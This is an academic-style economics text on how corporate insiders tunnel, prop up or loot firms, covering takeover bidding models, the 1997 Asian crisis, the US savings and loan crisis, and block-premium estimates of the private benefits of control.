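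Russia's experience after Vladimir Putin's election in 2000 is consistent with this. Gomez and Mironov, in *Tax Enforcement and Income Diversion* (2019), found that insiders diverted less as tax enforcement tightened, both at firms that the authorities had targeted as tax evaders and at the largest firms in the sample. Insiders at the largest firms may have feared becoming targets too. The Russian economy was also recovering in these years, which would have made honest management more attractive, so enforcement may not fully explain the drop in diversion.

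Investors can reward good behaviour by paying more for the insider's shares, or for new shares that the firm needs to sell. This works only if they can tell honest insiders from dishonest ones. If they can't, they apply the same discount for the risk of theft to every firm's shares, and an honest insider gets a lower price despite having stolen nothing.

Skill mainly affects what the insider can earn honestly. A factory director who spent his career meeting production targets in a planned economy may not know how to find customers, but he can still sell the machinery. Morals matter too, since some people wouldn't strip a firm even if they were sure to get away with it. But if control of the firm is for sale, someone willing to strip it may soon buy them out.

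### Why dishonest buyers outbid honest ones

An honest buyer values a controlling stake at its share of the firm's profits, while a dishonest buyer also counts what he expects to take, less the waste. In the diversion model, the fraction of the firm's value that a stake of α is worth to him is α + (1 − α)²/(2c) if he takes only part of the profits, and 1 − c/2 if he takes everything. With c at 0.4, a buyer of half the shares would take everything and waste 20 percent of the firm's value, so he would pay up to 80 percent of that value for the stake.

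To match his bid, an honest buyer must make the firm more valuable. The table shows how many times more valuable, assuming both buyers have enough money.

| Controlling stake for sale | Improvement needed, c = 2 | Improvement needed, c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 times | 8.0 times |
| 50% | 1.13 times | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 1.00 times | 1.01 times |

A good manager might raise the value of a neglected factory by 13 percent, or possibly 60 percent, but is very unlikely to make it worth eight times as much. Where the law is weak and a small stake gives control, bad owners therefore tend to drive out good ones. Stripping one firm can also give an owner cash to bid for the next, while an honest owner's money is still invested in the first.

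Buyers also have a reason to keep their stakes small. In the 1998 model of Burkart and colleagues, a buyer has to persuade thousands of small shareholders to sell. None of them thinks their own sale will decide the outcome, so they all hold out for what the shares will be worth under the new owner. The buyer makes no profit on the shares, so his gain comes from what he diverts afterwards. Since a larger stake would make diversion more expensive for him, he buys just enough shares for control.

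Buying an existing block privately has a similar effect. *Agency Conflicts in Public and Negotiated Transfers of Corporate Control* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi, 2000) compares such deals with public offers to all shareholders. Public offers leave the new insider with a larger stake, so he takes less and the firm is worth more. The buyer and the owner of the block still prefer the private deal, because the small shareholders would get the gain from a public offer.

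### When an honest buyer still wins

An honest buyer has the best chance if the winner must buy the whole firm. Suppose he would make it worth $100 million and a dishonest rival would make it worth $90 million before taking anything. With c at 1, half of the shares are worth $50 million to the honest buyer and about $56 million to the rival, who wins. If they have to bid for all the shares, the honest buyer can offer $100 million and the rival only $90 million. The rival gains nothing from diversion in that case, because he would be stealing from himself. (He could still loot the firm at its lenders' expense.)

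Many countries have a mandatory bid rule, under which anyone who acquires more than a certain share of the votes, usually 30 percent or a third, must offer to buy out the other shareholders at a fair price. This makes the sale more like a contest for the whole firm, but it also makes good takeovers more expensive. *Efficient and Inefficient Sales of Corporate Control* (Bebchuk, 1994) finds that the free sale of controlling blocks, as in the United States, makes beneficial transfers easier but prevents fewer harmful ones than a rule giving all shareholders an equal opportunity to sell.

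Stepanov concludes that the mandatory bid rule, which makes a buyer of control bid for everyone else's shares, is useful where legal protection is weak and can do harm where it is strong. Strong protection already deters the worst buyers, because they depend most on what they can divert, so the rule mainly blocks takeovers that would have improved the firm. But a country whose courts can't stop an insider from selling the firm's output to himself at half price may not be able to enforce the rule either.

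A worse buyer can also win a takeover because he has more money of his own. *Legal Investor Protection and Takeovers* (Burkart, Gromb and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one buyer would make a firm worth 100 and the other would make it worth 90. The law lets either of them divert 30 percent of that value. Lenders can't collect what the new owner diverts, so the better buyer can borrow 70 and the worse one 63. The better buyer has no money of his own, but his rival adds 8 to what he borrows and wins by 71 to 70. If the law limits diversion to 10 percent, the better buyer can borrow 90 and wins, because his rival can raise only 89.

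Both buyers divert the same fraction in this example. If the better one could commit to diverting nothing, he could borrow the full 100 and win even under the weaker law. Burkart and colleagues find that safeguards set up by the firm itself can provide this commitment if they are cheap enough. Listing shares in the United States, which brings a company under American disclosure rules, may be one such safeguard. In Gómez and Mironov's Russian data, companies with an American listing diverted 0.77 percentage points less of their revenue to shell firms than other companies. But it's unclear from the data whether the listing restrained the insiders or whether insiders who already took less were more willing to list.

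## How crises change the choice: propping and the Asian collapse of 1997

An insider who plans to steal from a firm for years needs the firm to survive. The controller's dilemma left this out because the insider could only run the firm honestly or strip it. In that example, the firm earns $100 a year, and the insider owns 40 percent and could strip it for $300. At a discount rate of 15 percent, an honest $40 a year is worth about $267 to him, so he strips the firm. If he can also divert part of each year's profits, with c at 2 in the diversion model, he takes 30 percent and ends up with $49 a year, counting his dividends and subtracting the waste. That is worth about $327, so he keeps the firm going. The outside owners receive $42 a year, compared with $60 under honest management and nothing if he had stripped the firm.

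The chance to steal a little every year can therefore stop an insider from taking everything at once, if he expects the firm to survive. An economic crisis puts its survival in doubt. Thailand let its currency float in July 1997, and the crisis quickly spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Some insiders responded by putting their own money into their firms, which is known as propping.

*Propping and Tunneling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003) collects several cases of propping from the press. Lee Kun Hee, head of the family that controls the Samsung group, used some of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was close to bankruptcy in 1999. The owners of CP Group, a Thai conglomerate, sold stakes in a Chinese motorcycle maker and a Thai supermarket chain, apparently to raise cash for their listed Thai companies.

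### The insider's options in a bad year

Friedman and colleagues built a model in which the same insider steals from the firm in some years and props it up in others. The firm starts each year with cash I. The insider owns a fraction α of the firm and knows R, the revenue that each invested dollar will bring that year. Outside investors never learn R. The insider takes S from the cash and wastes S²/(2k) in the process, where k is higher if the law is weaker. If S is negative, he is putting his own money in.

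The firm invests what is left, receives R(I − S) and owes its lenders a fixed payment D. If it can't pay, it closes, and the insider loses all future dividends and all future chances to steal. Let F be what that future income is worth to him today. If the firm survives, his total is

α[R(I − S) − D] + S − S²/(2k) + F

If it closes, he has only S − S²/(2k). The most he can get that way is k/2, by taking S = k.

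In an invented example, a firm has $100 million in cash and owes lenders $120 million at the end of the year. The insider owns 30 percent, and his future income is worth $100 million to him. The law is weak enough (k is 100) that he can take all the cash, though he wastes half of it in the process. For simplicity, he wastes nothing when he puts money in.

| Revenue per dollar invested | What he does if the firm has no debt | What he does if it owes $120 million |
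|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Takes $25 million | Takes $25 million |
| $1.50 | Takes $55 million | Takes $20 million |
| $1.00 | Takes $70 million | Puts in $20 million |
| $0.60 | Takes $82 million | Takes all $100 million |

Without debt, the controlling insider takes k(1 − αR). Theft rises as returns fall, because a dollar left in the firm earns him less. In a good year the debt makes no difference, since the firm invests $75 million, receives $187.5 million and pays its lenders easily.

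When each dollar invested returns $1.50, the firm has to invest $80 million to earn the $120 million it owes. The insider would like to take $55 million, but the firm would then fail, so he takes only $20 million. At $1.00, the firm's $100 million in cash is not enough, so he adds $20 million of his own. At $0.60, he would have to add $100 million, which is all his future income is worth. He can get $50 million after waste by emptying the firm, so he empties it. This is looting, because the lenders are left with the unpaid debt.

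Keeping the firm alive means giving up that $50 million, so he will put in at most the other $50 million of his future income. With $150 million invested, the firm can pay its lenders only if each dollar brings in at least 80 cents. If returns fall from just above 80 cents to just below it, a rescue becomes a total loss, even though neither the law nor his stake has changed.

The threshold depends on how much the insider values his future income from the firm. If that income were worth only $40 million to him, he would never put money in, and he would loot the firm whenever a dollar invested returned less than about $1.34. He might value it so little because he expects to lose control or because the slump looks likely to last. Friedman and colleagues assume that bad years tend to follow bad years, so a deep shock makes a rescue both more expensive and less worthwhile. They contrast the Asian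 rescues with Russia after its devaluation of August 1998, when insiders looted most of the firms and banks that collapsed.

### Debt as a commitment to prop

In the model, a firm with no debt can't go bankrupt, so the insider never has to rescue it and takes more as returns fall. Fixed debt payments give him a reason to take less. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this is why firms can borrow at all in countries with weak courts, where lenders can't count on seizing collateral. Bankruptcy in Thailand typically took up to ten years, and in 1999 one informed observer had yet to hear of Hong Kong liquidators recovering any assets from mainland China. But a firm that defaults will generally find it hard to borrow again, so an insider who wants the firm to have a future will pay to avoid default. Borrowing also lets him sell fewer shares, which leaves him with a larger stake and so less reason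 to steal.

The commitment helps investors after a moderate shock and hurts them after a severe one. When a dollar brings in $1.00, the lenders in the example receive their full $120 million. If the firm had raised money only by selling shares, the insider would have taken $70 million and left the outside shareholders about $21 million. When a dollar brings in $0.60, outside shareholders in the firm that sold only shares would still receive about $7.6 million, while the indebted firm's lenders and shareholders get nothing. Friedman and colleagues think this may help explain why countries with weak institutions can grow fast for years and then collapse.

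All of this depends on default hurting the insider. In the model, a firm that misses a payment closes, but Thailand Petrochemical Industries had still not agreed new terms with its creditors more than two years after it stopped paying them. If an insider can stop paying lenders and keep the firm, debt commits him to very little. He would then pay only because he needs new loans, and in a general crisis nobody may be willing to lend to him whether he pays or not.

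### Looking for propping in share prices

Propping is harder to document than tunneling because the people who benefit don't complain. In the United States, an insider who props up a listed firm must fully disclose the support, but in much of Asia he could prop one up in secret, for instance by having his private company overpay for the firm's products. Friedman and colleagues therefore looked for signs of propping in share prices.

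They assumed that a structure that makes it easy to take money out of a firm also makes it easy to put money in. If so, firms in pyramids should be the most likely to receive support in a crisis, and their shareholders should worry less about debt. The sample was 305 nonfinancial firms in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, with share returns from July 1997 to August 1998.

Firms with more debt did worse. An extra 10 percentage points of debt went with a return about 4.4 points lower among the 184 firms outside pyramids, and about 1.9 points lower among the 121 firms in pyramids. When Friedman and colleagues pooled the two groups, the difference between these figures was only just statistically significant. The pooled results also suggest that a pyramid firm with little debt did worse than a similar firm outside a pyramid, as one would expect if investors feared tunneling.

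This is fairly weak evidence for propping, since nobody observed a payment. The pattern would look much the same if banks had been slower to cut off credit to firms in powerful groups.

A second prediction is that firms with poor governance should borrow more, because they need the commitment more. Friedman and colleagues studied 447 emerging-market firms that the broker Credit Lyonnais Securities Asia had rated from 1 to 100 on corporate governance. A score 10 points higher was associated with a debt ratio about 2.3 percentage points lower. Asian firms accounted for most of this relationship. In a separate sample from Western Europe, where courts are stronger, the relationship was much weaker, and firms with a US listing had more debt. That fits the theory, but Friedman and colleagues say they are not confident that the regressions isolate the effect of governance. Diversified firms, for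 example, may borrow more simply because their revenues are steadier.

### Governance and the depth of the crisis

Propping matters when a firm is close to failing. Most Asian firms survived the crisis, and for them the model implies that theft makes a downturn worse for outside owners. Suppose revenue per dollar invested drops from $2.50 to $1.50 at the invented firm without debt. If the firm is run honestly, it is worth 40 percent less to its outside owners. If an insider is stealing, he also raises his take from $25 million to $55 million, and what is left for them drops from about $131 million to $47 million, or 64 percent.

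*Corporate governance in the Asian financial crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 2000) examines this effect across the emerging markets open to foreign capital. Measures of corporate governance, particularly of how well minority shareholders were protected, explained the size of currency and stock market falls better than the standard macroeconomic measures did. The paper suggests that worse prospects lead managers to take more, which makes asset prices fall further. *Coase and the Reform of Securities Markets* (Johnson, 2000), a review of the research, is more cautious, calling governance "at least as convincing an explanation" as the macroeconomic ones.

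Studies of individual firms point the same way. Lemmon and Lins (2003), in *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, studied 800 firms in eight East Asian countries. As the diversion model would predict, firms whose managers had a high level of control, with control rights separated from their cash-flow rights, had share returns 10 to 20 percentage points lower than other firms during the crisis.

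Mitton (2002), in *A cross-firm analysis of the impact of corporate governance*, studied 398 firms in the five worst-hit countries. Shares did significantly better at firms with a US listing or an auditor from one of the six big international accounting firms, firms where outsiders held large blocks of shares, and firms that stuck to one line of business. Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, found a similar pattern within Korea, where share values fell less at firms with better disclosure and firms where foreign investors unconnected to the insiders held larger stakes.

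The result for diversified firms is the hardest to interpret. Johnson notes that their divisions may compete for investment through internal politics, which could get worse in a downturn even if nobody is stealing. Firms with foreign auditors and US listings may also have exported more, and a falling currency helps exporters.

A difference of 10 to 20 points is far less than near-total loss, even if theft explains all of it. But the comparison is with other firms rather than with honest management, so it leaves out any increase in what insiders at the better firms took during the crisis.

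### Could something other than theft explain the falls?

Glen and Singh (2005), in *Corporate Governance, Competition, and Finance*, doubt that governance had much to do with the crisis. They were responding mainly to the American officials Alan Greenspan and Lawrence Summers and to the International Monetary Fund, who had blamed the way Asian firms did business. Glen and Singh point out that the same countries had grown extremely fast for three decades with the same kind of governance. By the mid-1990s, however, their governments had opened their financial systems and stopped coordinating private investment. India escaped the crisis even though its companies had more debt relative to equity than companies in Thailand or Indonesia. In their view, China and India were spared because they had kept more of their capital controls.

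The first point is weaker than it looks, because the model predicts that bad governance does little visible harm in a boom. The insider in the example takes nothing if a dollar left in the firm brings in more than $3.33, because he then earns more by leaving it there, so he would look honest throughout the boom. The argument about financial opening is harder to dismiss, but it mainly concerns what started the crisis. Johnson, Boone and colleagues set out to explain why the crisis was deeper in some countries than in others, and both explanations could be right.

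Glen and Singh also test whether the crisis hit countries where families controlled more of business, and the result depends on how control is measured. If we average their figures, the top 15 families controlled about 45 percent of the value of listed companies in the four countries they count as crisis-hit, and 28 percent in five other Asian economies. Measured against GDP, the averages are 37 and 40 percent, so the difference nearly disappears. Glen and Singh count the Philippines among the economies that escaped, while Friedman and colleagues put it among the five worst hit. Counting it as crisis-hit widens the first gap and leaves the second close to zero. Family control is also only a rough proxy for weak investor protection. The Wallenberg family, for example, controls a large part of Swedish industry, though Sweden protects shareholders fairly well.

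The cross-country studies cover few countries, and those with weak investor protection tend to have other weaknesses too. Johnson reports that countries with a civil law tradition, where minority shareholders have less protection, are also likely to have more corruption and less effective government. A governance index could therefore be measuring a government's inability to manage a crisis. The firm-level studies are less exposed to this problem because firms in the same country share the same government. Johnson also lists similar firm-level results from other crises, including Mexico in 1994–95 and Turkey in 1998, so the pattern isn't limited to one crisis.

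Share prices at badly governed firms may still have fallen for reasons unrelated to theft. *Cronyism and Capital Controls* (Johnson and Mitton) reports that politically connected firms in Malaysia lost an estimated $60 billion in market value between July 1997 and August 1998. About 9 percent of that, or $5.4 billion, came from the falling value of their connections, because investors expected the government to have fewer subsidies to hand out. A firm that loses a subsidy is worth less even if its insiders take nothing. *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System* (Joh, 2004) reports that Korean companies were already earning less than their cost of capital before the crisis, so some of the fall in their shares may have been investors recognising bad investments. However, *Corporate Governance in Asia*, a survey of the research by Claessens and Fan, reports that most studies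 do not suggest Asian firms were badly run, while the evidence for weak protection of minority shareholders is clearer.

*Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?* (Bae, Baek and colleagues, 2012) found that Asian firms with weaker governance lost more value in the crisis and rebounded more strongly afterwards. This fits a model in which insiders take more when returns are low and less when returns recover. The rebound is harder to explain if these firms were simply worse businesses, though firms whose shares are riskier for any reason would also fall further and rise faster.

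The rebound is also evidence of how much insiders took. Assets that have left a firm for good don't contribute to a recovery in its shares. If badly governed firms regained more of their value than others, a good part of the earlier fall probably reflected fear of theft that hadn't happened yet, though investors who sold at the bottom still lost the money.

### Whose income propping protects

In a good year, the insider in the example receives about $42 million. Roughly $20 million is his share of the dividends, and the other $22 million is what he keeps from stealing, after waste. When he puts $20 million into the firm in a bad year, he is protecting both sources of income. The outside shareholders benefit only from the dividends, which pay them about $47 million in a good year, compared with $91 million if he were honest.

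A rescue doesn't make the controlling insider more honest later. Johnson argues that an insider's reputation for treating shareholders well gives them little protection in a downturn, because he can expropriate them for a few years and then return to the capital markets.

A controlling owner may fund a rescue partly with other shareholders' money. The Salim group, which controlled companies across Southeast Asia, sold private assets in the Netherlands to bail out its listed businesses in Indonesia and the Philippines. It also moved money from a listed company in Hong Kong into a listed company in Indonesia. Some of the Hong Kong company's minority shareholders objected that they were paying for the rescue. The transfer was propping for the Indonesian shareholders but may well have been tunneling for those in Hong Kong.

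## Looting when someone else covers the debts

An insider who plans to empty a firm usually has to borrow from lenders who can guess his plan. They charge more interest, ask for collateral or refuse to lend, which limits how much he can take. The limit disappears if a government guarantees the debts. Depositors at an insured bank get their money back whatever the owner does, so they have no reason to watch him. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, concluded that some owners in this position would deliberately drive a solvent bank into bankruptcy.

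### The condition for looting

Let V be what a firm is truly worth to its owner under honest management, after its debts. Let M be the most he can pay himself now. Limited liability means he doesn't have to repay the firm's debts out of his own pocket. If M is less than V, he earns most by running the firm well. He loots it if

M > V

V includes future income, so insiders have less to lose by looting a firm with poor prospects. Expected future income also led some Asian insiders to prop up their firms.

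Suppose a bank has loans worth $200 million and owes insured depositors $190 million. It is truly worth $10 million, but inflated accounting profits allow the owner to pay himself $30 million. He has the bank take in $30 million of new deposits and pays the money to himself. The bank now owes $220 million against loans worth $200 million, so the insurer has to find $20 million. (The example leaves out interest.)

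So far the owner has gained exactly what the insurer has lost. But he no longer cares what the loans are worth, because he keeps each dollar he pays himself today, while each dollar the bank earns later goes to the insurer. So he will choose whichever loans produce the highest reported profit now. Suppose half of the bank's loans go to developers whose buildings cost $100 million and turn out to be worth $60 million. The insurer then has to cover M − V plus the $40 million of destroyed value.

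| | Owner receives | Insurer pays | Value destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest management | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Payout of $30 million, sound loans | $30 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Payout of $30 million, bad loans | $30 million | $60 million | $40 million |

In the last case, the insurer loses six times what the bank was worth and three times what the owner gained by looting it. Tunneling can't cost shareholders more than their stake, but a guarantor's loss depends on how much the firm can borrow.

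The condition also covers illegal payments, once the owner subtracts the expected penalties. If fraud would let him take $50 million, and he considers the risk of prison and lawsuits equivalent to losing $15 million, fraud is worth $35 million to him, which is more than the legal payout of $30 million.

### Why full ownership doesn't help

A sole owner gains nothing by tunneling, but he can still loot, since the money comes from creditors. Looting is also easier for him because no other shareholder can object. Akerlof and Romer consider this crucial to what happened at American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in deposits and traditionally lent them to home buyers. Until 1982, a thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and none could hold more than 10 percent. Regulators then allowed a single person or company to own an entire thrift.

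Southmark owned all of San Jacinto Savings, a Texas thrift. In 1988 it gave San Jacinto a group of companies in exchange for real estate. Regulators approved the swap because an investment bank had valued the companies at $140.6 million. By 1990 the companies were clearly worth less than nothing. Insiders who tunnel by making a firm overpay for assets use the same kind of transaction, but San Jacinto had no minority shareholders to bear the loss. Its failure cost the government about $1.4 billion, though most of that loss must have had other causes.

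### How accounting rules raised the payout limit

The thrifts' troubles began when interest rates rose in the late 1970s. They held long-term, fixed-rate mortgages and now had to pay depositors more than those mortgages earned. By 1980 the industry's debts exceeded the market value of its assets by more than $100 billion. The federal insurance fund for thrifts couldn't cover the gap, so the government relaxed the rules instead.

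Required capital, the owners' money that a thrift must keep as a cushion, fell from 5 to 3 percent by 1982, and new thrifts had 20 years to reach even that level. According to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, a new thrift with $2 million of capital could hold $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. With so little of the owner's money at stake, even slightly inflated profits could push M above V.

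Goodwill was one way to inflate reported profits. In an example from Akerlof and Romer, a failing thrift owes depositors $3.8 billion and holds mortgages with a face value of $4 billion that would sell for only $3 billion. A second thrift takes it over for nothing and records the $800 million shortfall as goodwill. The buyer can report the $1 billion gap between the mortgages' price and their face value as income over seven years, or about $143 million a year. It can write off the goodwill over 40 years, at $20 million a year. After that write-off and $80 million a year in interest on the shortfall, its reported profit rises by $43 million a year. The owner can pay this out, although the buyer has taken on $800 million of debt that the mortgages don't cover.

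Construction loans worked faster. In an example from the FDIC, a developer wants to borrow $1 million for two years. The thrift adds $240,000 of interest and a $40,000 fee to the loan, then pays itself both amounts from the loan money. It can report $280,000 of income before the developer has paid anything. The loan can't default during those two years because the interest is already covered. Developers often had no personal liability when such loans later defaulted.

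Honest developers with reputations to protect would avoid such a deal, so looters needed dishonest or inexperienced ones. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, paid finder's fees to anyone who brought in a new "developer" with clean enough finances to satisfy the examiners. Developers and thrift owners sold land back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices to justify larger loans. Empire's assets grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and it failed in March 1984.

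### Texas land and Chilean banks

Looters can also mislead people who have nothing to do with them. In Akerlof and Romer's model of the Dallas land market, some developers know the true demand for buildings and the rest infer it from land prices. When looters' partners start buying, the uninformed developers mistake the higher prices for a sign of real demand and buy more, which pushes prices up again. If a fraction β of developers rely on prices, land prices rise 1/(1 − β) times as much as they would if everyone were informed, so they rise ten times as much when only one developer in ten is informed.

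Dallas developers kept building for a long time. In 1986 about 32 percent of office space was vacant in both Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth, but developers built 14.1 million square feet in Dallas–Fort Worth that year, compared with 4.3 million in Houston. By 1987, 29 percent of real estate loans at Texas thrifts were delinquent. Even at the more tightly regulated Texas banks, 13 percent of real estate loans weren't performing.

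Robert Hall, an economist who commented on the paper, accepted that Dallas had overbuilt but doubted the multiplier, which requires honest developers to be remarkably naive. A trade newspaper that Akerlof and Romer quote had printed warnings about overbuilding since June 1982. Careless lending by the thrifts could explain much of the boom without the multiplier.

In Chile, looters could profit from an exchange rate that was about to collapse. The government fixed the peso at 39 to the dollar in June 1979, but Chilean prices and wages kept rising, so people came to expect a devaluation. Interest on peso loans was around 50 percent a year, while Chilean banks could borrow dollars abroad at about 15 percent because foreign lenders expected the Chilean government to cover the banks' debts.

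Regulators required banks to match dollar debts with dollar loans. A bank could comply by lending the dollars it had borrowed at 20 percent to a firm in the same business group, and that firm could then lend pesos at 50 percent. For every $100 borrowed, the group could report about $35 a year in profit until the devaluation, when the firm would default. Owners who had put in $5 for every $100 borrowed could take out seven times their stake in a year.

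Chilean banks' foreign debt grew tenfold between 1978 and 1982, and the construction industry's dollar debt rose by 284 percent in 1981 alone. The financial system collapsed in 1982, and the government became responsible for much of the foreign debt. Conservatively run banks survived the devaluation, which suggests that the others could have survived it too. But Akerlof and Romer did not estimate how much the owners kept, and Hall thought this part of their account was incomplete.

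### Looting or gambling?

Most economists had blamed the thrift losses on gambling for resurrection, in which the owner of a weak bank makes risky loans, keeps the profit if they pay off and leaves the loss to the insurer if they don't. Suppose the owner of the $10 million bank takes a bet with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $50 million. He ends up with either $40 million or nothing. His average outcome is $20 million, twice what the bank was worth, even though the bet loses $10 million on average.

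A gambler wants to win, so he has reason to check his borrowers and keep costs down. A looter lacks that reason because he gets his $30 million whether or not the loans are repaid. Akerlof and Romer point to thrifts that didn't verify loan applications or even have borrowers fill them in. FCA, a California thrift that grew to $34 billion in assets, reportedly lent to any developer willing to pay 20 percent interest plus fees, a policy that attracts people who don't expect to repay.

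Gregory Mankiw, the paper's other discussant, was not convinced. He argued that an owner who is gambling would sensibly take out as much as he can in the meantime, so looting and gambling go together. He added that gambling is unlikely to attract the best bankers, which could explain some of the sloppy lending. He also suggested that the owners of Texas thrifts might have been praised for their foresight if oil prices had doubled in 1986 instead of halving. His last point applies better to ordinary Texas office buildings than to land that colluding buyers had sold back and forth to raise its price.

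### How much of the thrift losses was fraud?

The FDIC's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost of the crisis at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the thrift industry the rest. Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 thrifts failed, at an average cost of about $147 million. Some published totals are far higher, including the $500 billion in Calavita, Pontell and Tillman's *Fraud and Politics in the Savings and Loan Crisis*. Curry and Shibut object that many estimates add decades of interest to the amount borrowed for the cleanup. They compare this to saying that a $100,000 house costs more than $300,000 because the buyer pays that much over the life of the mortgage.

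The GAO's *Thrift Failures* (1989), a study by the auditing arm of the US Congress, examined 26 of the costliest thrift failures and reported indications of fraud or insider abuse at all 26 thrifts. Examiners had criticised 17 of them for excessive pay. One thrift's president collected almost $1 million in fees for referring borrowers to it, after regulators had told him he couldn't accept such fees. Regulators expected to lose at least $5.1 million on some of the loans to those borrowers.

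The GAO also looked at 26 solvent thrifts in the same areas, which had mostly obeyed the rules and survived the same slump. Regulators had helped choose these thrifts for being well managed, which weakens the comparison. The regulators also defined fraud and insider abuse broadly, and they blamed the failures on the economy and on poor management before they had stepped in.

Akerlof and Romer tried to estimate the losses from looting. Thrifts where investigators had the strongest evidence of fraud cost the government about $54 billion, but fraud may not have caused all of those losses. Their better evidence comes from comparing thrifts owned by shareholders with mutual thrifts, which legally belonged to their depositors and whose managers had much less to gain from looting. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 percent of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, compared with 8.1 percent of the mutuals.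 If all thrifts had behaved like the mutuals, the crisis would have cost just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars instead of about $140 billion.

The difference of $80 billion includes looting, gambling and incompetence. Hall agreed that the comparison points towards looting, since the same regulators supervised both kinds of thrift, but he saw little evidence of how much owners had taken. He thought excessive dividends and salaries would have yielded only a few million dollars per thrift before regulators noticed. A small take is compatible with the theory, because a looter doesn't mind destroying far more than he gains, but it also makes looting hard to tell apart from bad management.

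Government policy made the losses larger, whatever the owners' motives were. The FDIC's history calls the crisis a "massive public policy failure" and cites an estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The insurance fund then had only $6.3 billion. With interest, $25 billion would have grown to roughly $50 billion by 1993, close to the figure from the mutual thrifts. So perhaps two-fifths of the final cost came from the original interest-rate losses, and the rest from letting weakly supervised thrifts stay open and grow. It is still unclear how much of that second part was looting. *The Savings and Loan Debacle Twenty-Five Years Later* (Steinreich, 2014) noted that economists had still not settled the causes.

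### Later rules on capital, payouts and closure

In 1989 Congress abolished the thrifts' regulator and its insurance fund, provided an initial $50 billion to deal with failed thrifts, and began phasing out the use of goodwill as capital. Some healthy thrifts had taken over insolvent ones because regulators had promised to count the goodwill as capital. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken those contracts, and by July 2000, 141 buyers had sued.

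The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 bars a bank from paying dividends that would leave it short of capital. Regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity, which excludes goodwill, falls to 2 percent of its assets. If the invented bank had to keep capital of 4 percent, or $8 million, its owner could pay himself only $2 million, so M would be well below V. The law also made insurance premiums depend on risk, but this does little to deter looters. In 2000 the weakest banks paid up to 27 cents per $100 of deposits, or about $600,000 a year on $220 million.

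These limits work only if the accounts are roughly accurate. If the invented bank records its bad construction loans at the full $100 million, it appears to have $10 million of capital even though its debts exceed its assets by $30 million. Early closure has also had mixed results. In June 2000 regulators closed Monument National Bank in California, which had about $10 million in assets, when its tangible equity fell below 2 percent. The FDIC expected to lose less than $100,000. Six weeks later, a Minnesota bank with $30.1 million in assets failed at an estimated cost of $2.8 million, or about 9 percent of its assets.

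## Measuring what control is worth to insiders

Hall doubted the looting theory because nobody could show how much the thrift owners had kept. Tunneling is hard to measure too. Insiders can keep taking money only while outside owners can't prove it in court, so the largest amounts may be the hardest to document. But a buyer of control will pay for whatever he expects to take, even if he never tells anyone his plan. Economists therefore estimate the private benefits of control from the prices people pay for control.

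### The price of a controlling block

Someone who buys a controlling block gets a share of the firm's profits plus the private benefits. Someone who buys a few shares on the stock exchange gets only a share of the profits. The difference in price per share is the block premium, and multiplying it by the number of shares in the block gives an estimate of the private benefits. As a fraction of the market value of all the firm's shares, this is

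value of control = α × (block price − market price) / market price

where α is the block's share of the equity. The market price has to come from after the announcement, when investors know who the new owner will be. The economists Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced the method in 1989, using American sales.

Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, use the sale of Israel Corporation to illustrate how to measure the value of control. In January 1999 the Ofer brothers bought 53 percent of the company from the Eisenberg family at 508 shekels a share. The shares traded at 363 shekels after the announcement, so the brothers paid a 40 percent premium for the block. Multiplying that premium by the 53 percent stake gives a value of control equal to 21 percent of the market value of the equity.

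Outside owners lost a somewhat smaller fraction, because the price of 363 shekels already reflected what investors expected the Ofers to take. If private benefits are worth b times the market value of the equity, and taking them wastes nothing, the equity would be worth 1 + b times as much under honest management. Outside owners therefore lose b/(1 + b) of what their shares would otherwise be worth, or about 17 percent at Israel Corporation. By the same formula, a 90 percent loss corresponds to a value of control equal to 900 percent of the equity's market value.

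### Control sales in 39 countries

The published version of *Private benefits of control*, Dyck and Zingales (2004), covers 393 sales of controlling blocks in 39 countries. On average, control was worth 14 percent of the equity, with country averages ranging from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. The working paper covers 412 sales, made between 1990 and 2000. Its average is also 14 percent if each country counts equally, but 10 percent if each sale does.

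Dyck and Zingales included a sale only if it raised the buyer's stake from below 20 percent of the shares to above 20 percent. They left out sales where the law tied the price of the block to an offer for everyone else's shares, and sales between related parties. In September 2000, for example, the Thai businessman and politician Thaksin Shinawatra and his wife sold about 35 percent of Shin Corporation to their son and other relatives at 10 baht a share, when the market price was 177.

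Control was worth more than 25 percent of the equity in Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Mexico, Turkey and Venezuela. It was worth 3 percent or less in four European countries besides the United Kingdom (France, the Netherlands, Finland and Norway), in Japan, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong, and in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The working paper gives these figures for some of the countries:

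| Country | Mean | Median | Highest | Number of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65% | 49% | 299% | 11 |
| Czech Republic | 58% | 35% | 217% | 6 |
| Italy | 37% | 16% | 164% | 8 |
| Israel | 27% | 21% | 89% | 9 |
| Poland | 11% | 8% | 28% | 5 |
| United States | 2% | 2% | 40% | 47 |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 1% | 17% | 43 |
| Japan | −4% | −1% | 9% | 21 |

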